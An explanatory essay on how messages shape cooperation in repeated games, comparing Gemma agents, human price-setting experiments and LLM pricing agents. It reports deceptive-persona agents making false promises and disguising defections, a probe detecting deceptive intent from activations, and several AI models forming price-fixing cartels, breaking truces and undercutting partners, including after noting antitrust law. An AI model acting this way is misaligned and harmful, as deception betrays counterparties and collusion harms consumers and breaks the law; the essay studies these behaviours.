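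A message can help if it lets the partner tell an accident from exploitation. Pairs of Gemma 3 12B agents played games of 30 rounds, and each pairing of personas played 15 games without messages and 15 with them. In the games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its action, and its partner read the sentence before the next round. A message could therefore explain the last move or propose the next one, but it arrived too late to announce the current one.

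In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then took turns retaliating, one returning to cooperation just as the other punished it, and by round 20 both had settled into permanent defection. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both returned to cooperation in round 18.

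Across the games, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22. Both agents have to return for cooperation to resume. If they did so independently, the chance that both would return in the same round would rise from 0.8% to 4.8%. A shared message should help more than that, because it gives both agents the same cue. (If the figures count actions after the random reversals, 0.09 is about what an agent that never meant to cooperate would produce by accident.)

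Forgiveness worked partly because neutral agents were honest. They broke 1.1% of their cooperative signals, and agents with a benevolent persona broke none. Agents with a third persona put their own payoff first, and their prompt allowed them to consider misleading their opponents. They broke 84% of their cooperative signals, counting both false promises and deliberate defections passed off as accidents. It takes one bit of information to identify which of two equally likely actions an agent will take. These agents' messages carried 0.02 bits about their next action, compared with about 0.5 for agents with the other two personas.

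Lying didn't benefit agents in this game. When agents could exchange messages, a deceiver earned about 1.69 a round against a neutral partner, while two neutral agents earned 2.33 each. In a simulated population where more successful personas spread, deceivers died out once agents could talk.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also report that a classifier could detect the deceiver's intent from its internal activations, but not from its written reasoning. However, they took the activations as the model was stating its action, so the classifier may have detected only whether the next word would be "cooperate" or "defect", rather than a plan to deceive.

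### When cheated players can't withhold cooperation

The same personas fared very differently in the four-player game, where agents either harvest apples or do unpaid cleaning. Messages nearly doubled a lone deceiver's payoff among three benevolent agents. Among three neutral agents, messages raised the deceiver's payoff from 3.92 to 7.87 a round, so it gained even when its partners' prompts didn't make them care about its payoff.

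In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that stops cooperating with a liar cuts the liar's payoff from 5 to 1 and raises its own from 0 to 1. The agent can do this without anyone's help and without harming a third party.

Cleaning, by contrast, benefits everyone. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two of the four agents must clean to keep it from rising. If one of the two cleaners starts harvesting instead, the deceiver's share of the apples falls at once from a half to a third. But waste then accumulates and, past a limit, shrinks everyone's harvest, so no resident can reduce the deceiver's harvest without putting the other residents' at risk.

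Residents cleaned in 71–78% of their decisions when agents could talk, compared with 62–63% in silence. The deceiver pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds when it harvested, although the record showed everybody what it had done. Talk didn't favour every outsider, though. A neutral newcomer's payoff among three benevolent agents fell from 4.03 in silence to 1.50 with talk.

The two games also differ in group size and in whether messages are private, so the comparison doesn't prove that withholding cooperation explains the different outcomes. Giving residents a way to bar one agent from the harvest would test that explanation directly.

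### Talking each other out of punishment

Even when players can punish a cheat, they may not want to. Once Susan has slacked, Roberto's punishment makes both of them worse off than a fresh start would, so if they can talk, each has a reason to agree to the fresh start. Theorists call such an agreement renegotiation. If Susan foresees it, the threat of punishment won't deter her from slacking, so more talk can mean less cooperation.

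Cooper and Kühn tested this with 346 students at Case Western Reserve University. Pairs set a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. The table gives a player's payoff in period 1 and then in period 2.

| Own price | Partner sets Low | Partner sets Medium | Partner sets High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 15 / 30 | 54 / 56 | 54 / 56 |
| **Medium** | −24 / 4 | 45 / 90 | 114 / 96 |
| **High** | −24 / 4 | −24 / 4 | 60 / 120 |

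Played alone, period 1 has one equilibrium, in which both players set Low. Period 2 has three Pareto-ranked equilibria, so players can reward or punish what happened in period 1 even though the game is about to end. Two players who set High throughout get 180 each. A player who cheats with Medium in period 1 gets 114 + 30 = 144 if both then switch to Low, and 114 + 90 = 204 if they switch only to Medium. Only the threat of Low deters cheating, but after any cheating both players could gain 90 by agreeing to ignore it.

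Participants played this two-period game for 20 rounds, with a new partner each round, and could talk only in the last ten. By round 10, just 4% set High in period 1.

| Talk allowed in rounds 11–20 | High in period 1 | Cheated players who still set High in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to zero | – |
| Fixed messages about period 1 | Almost none by round 20 | 9% |
| Fixed messages, including threats | 12% in round 20 | 33% |
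| Chat before period 1 | Fell, then recovered to 72% | 45% |
| Chat before both periods | Highest, with no decline | 65% |

When players could chat only before period 1, explicit threats did the most to prevent cheating. Receiving a threat lowered the probability of cheating by 26 percentage points. Players who sent one were 40 percentage points less likely to cheat, though they may have been more cooperative to begin with. Threats were slightly more common when players were limited to fixed messages, but 90% of those threats were to play Medium, a punishment too mild to make cheating unprofitable.

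Players renegotiated much as the theory predicts. When one player had cheated and the pair could chat again, at least one of them proposed High for period 2 in 89% of cases, and cheated players forgave more often than in any other condition. As a result, cheating brought an average of 35 extra points by rounds 15 and 16. Yet collusion was also higher and steadier than in any other condition.

Cooper and Kühn think scolding made up for the weaker punishment. Cheated players scolded the cheat in 73% of cases, once with "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". The 56 participants who were never scolded broke only 2% of their agreements, though this is partly a selection effect, since people who rarely cheat are rarely scolded. The 20 who were scolded broke 49% of theirs, and scolding didn't reform them.

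A follow-up by Cooper and Kühn supports the explanation. Players could send only fixed messages between periods, which left no room for insults, and collusion neither rose nor fell. They also cite a similar experiment by Andersson and Wengström in which renegotiation through limited messages reduced cooperation. It is unclear whether a reproach would deter a language model. Gemma's messages made it more forgiving, but forgiveness made sense there because its partners often defected by accident.

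### Sellers that agree to keep prices up

Cooper and Kühn's players were in effect rival firms, whose customers would have paid higher prices if they colluded. Language models can keep prices high without talking. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two GPT-4 sellers kept prices above the competitive level, though they saw only past prices and their own sales and profits. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that similar agents can sustain high prices even when the cheapest seller gets all the sales, depending on how their owners deploy them.

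Restraint is harder to sustain with more sellers. If *n* sellers share a market equally, and any one of them can take the whole market for one round before profits vanish, restraint pays only when the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 4/5 for five. In the example runs in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices settled by period 196 with three sellers and by period 531 with four, but hadn't settled after 1,000 periods with five.

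A prompt can also partly replace conversation by giving agents a shared plan before play begins. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) told agents with no message channel that restraint would benefit everyone, and advised them to signal restraint and punish exploitation. These agents approached the best joint outcome, whereas agents told to consider only the current round settled at the one-shot equilibrium.

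In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran ten trading sessions with messages between sellers and ten without. Five GPT-4.1 sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers, also language models, valued it at $100. The competitive price was $90. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, so a session could have at most 150 trades. The last column estimates the number of trades by dividing total profit by the average profit per lot.

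| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages, with an overseer reading them | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

With messages, sellers asked for more than $90 on average and their asking prices converged. The prices they received rose by less than $3, and the confidence intervals overlap. Their profit appears to have fallen, though that difference is uncertain too. Buyers probably lost more, because trade shrank by nearly half. Their combined gain fell from roughly $980 to $410. So talk helped these sellers agree on high asking prices, but the outcome was not efficient even for them.

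An overseer that could revoke trading licences kept prices down, except when the chief executive also sent sellers a message threatening to decommission them for thin margins. Sellers could message each other in every session with this threat, so these sessions can't show how much of the price rise came from talk.

A high price is a collusive equilibrium only if undercutting it is unprofitable. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market, forcing one agent to deviate in the copy, and comparing its rival's behavior in the two markets. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Two sets of small models trained by trial and error earned the same high profits against their own copies, but one set ignored price cuts and the other matched them, a difference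 that prices alone couldn't reveal.

When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B agents in a trading market send one message per period, 79–84% of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no agent responded when another deviated. Qwen3-8B is a small model, but its messages lacked the threats that had made chat effective for Cooper and Kühn's participants.

Agents in richer simulations make explicit agreements. In one run in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sellers proposed a fixed price of 15 on the first turn and kept to it. In another, three sellers gradually raised their prices to 15 by the tenth turn while describing their moves as competitive, so the explicit cartel seems to have reached the same price sooner. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's business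 simulations. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. These tests did not include runs without communication for comparison.

Many such agreements don't last. In Andon Labs' vending-machine contests of July 2026, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 had noted that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors.

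Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one of Sol's truces. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. It gave up one cent a bottle and could win most of the customers. It could still charge them almost the cartel price unless the other sellers responded with deeper cuts. In this account, Sol promised everyone a profit and mentioned no penalty for undercutting.
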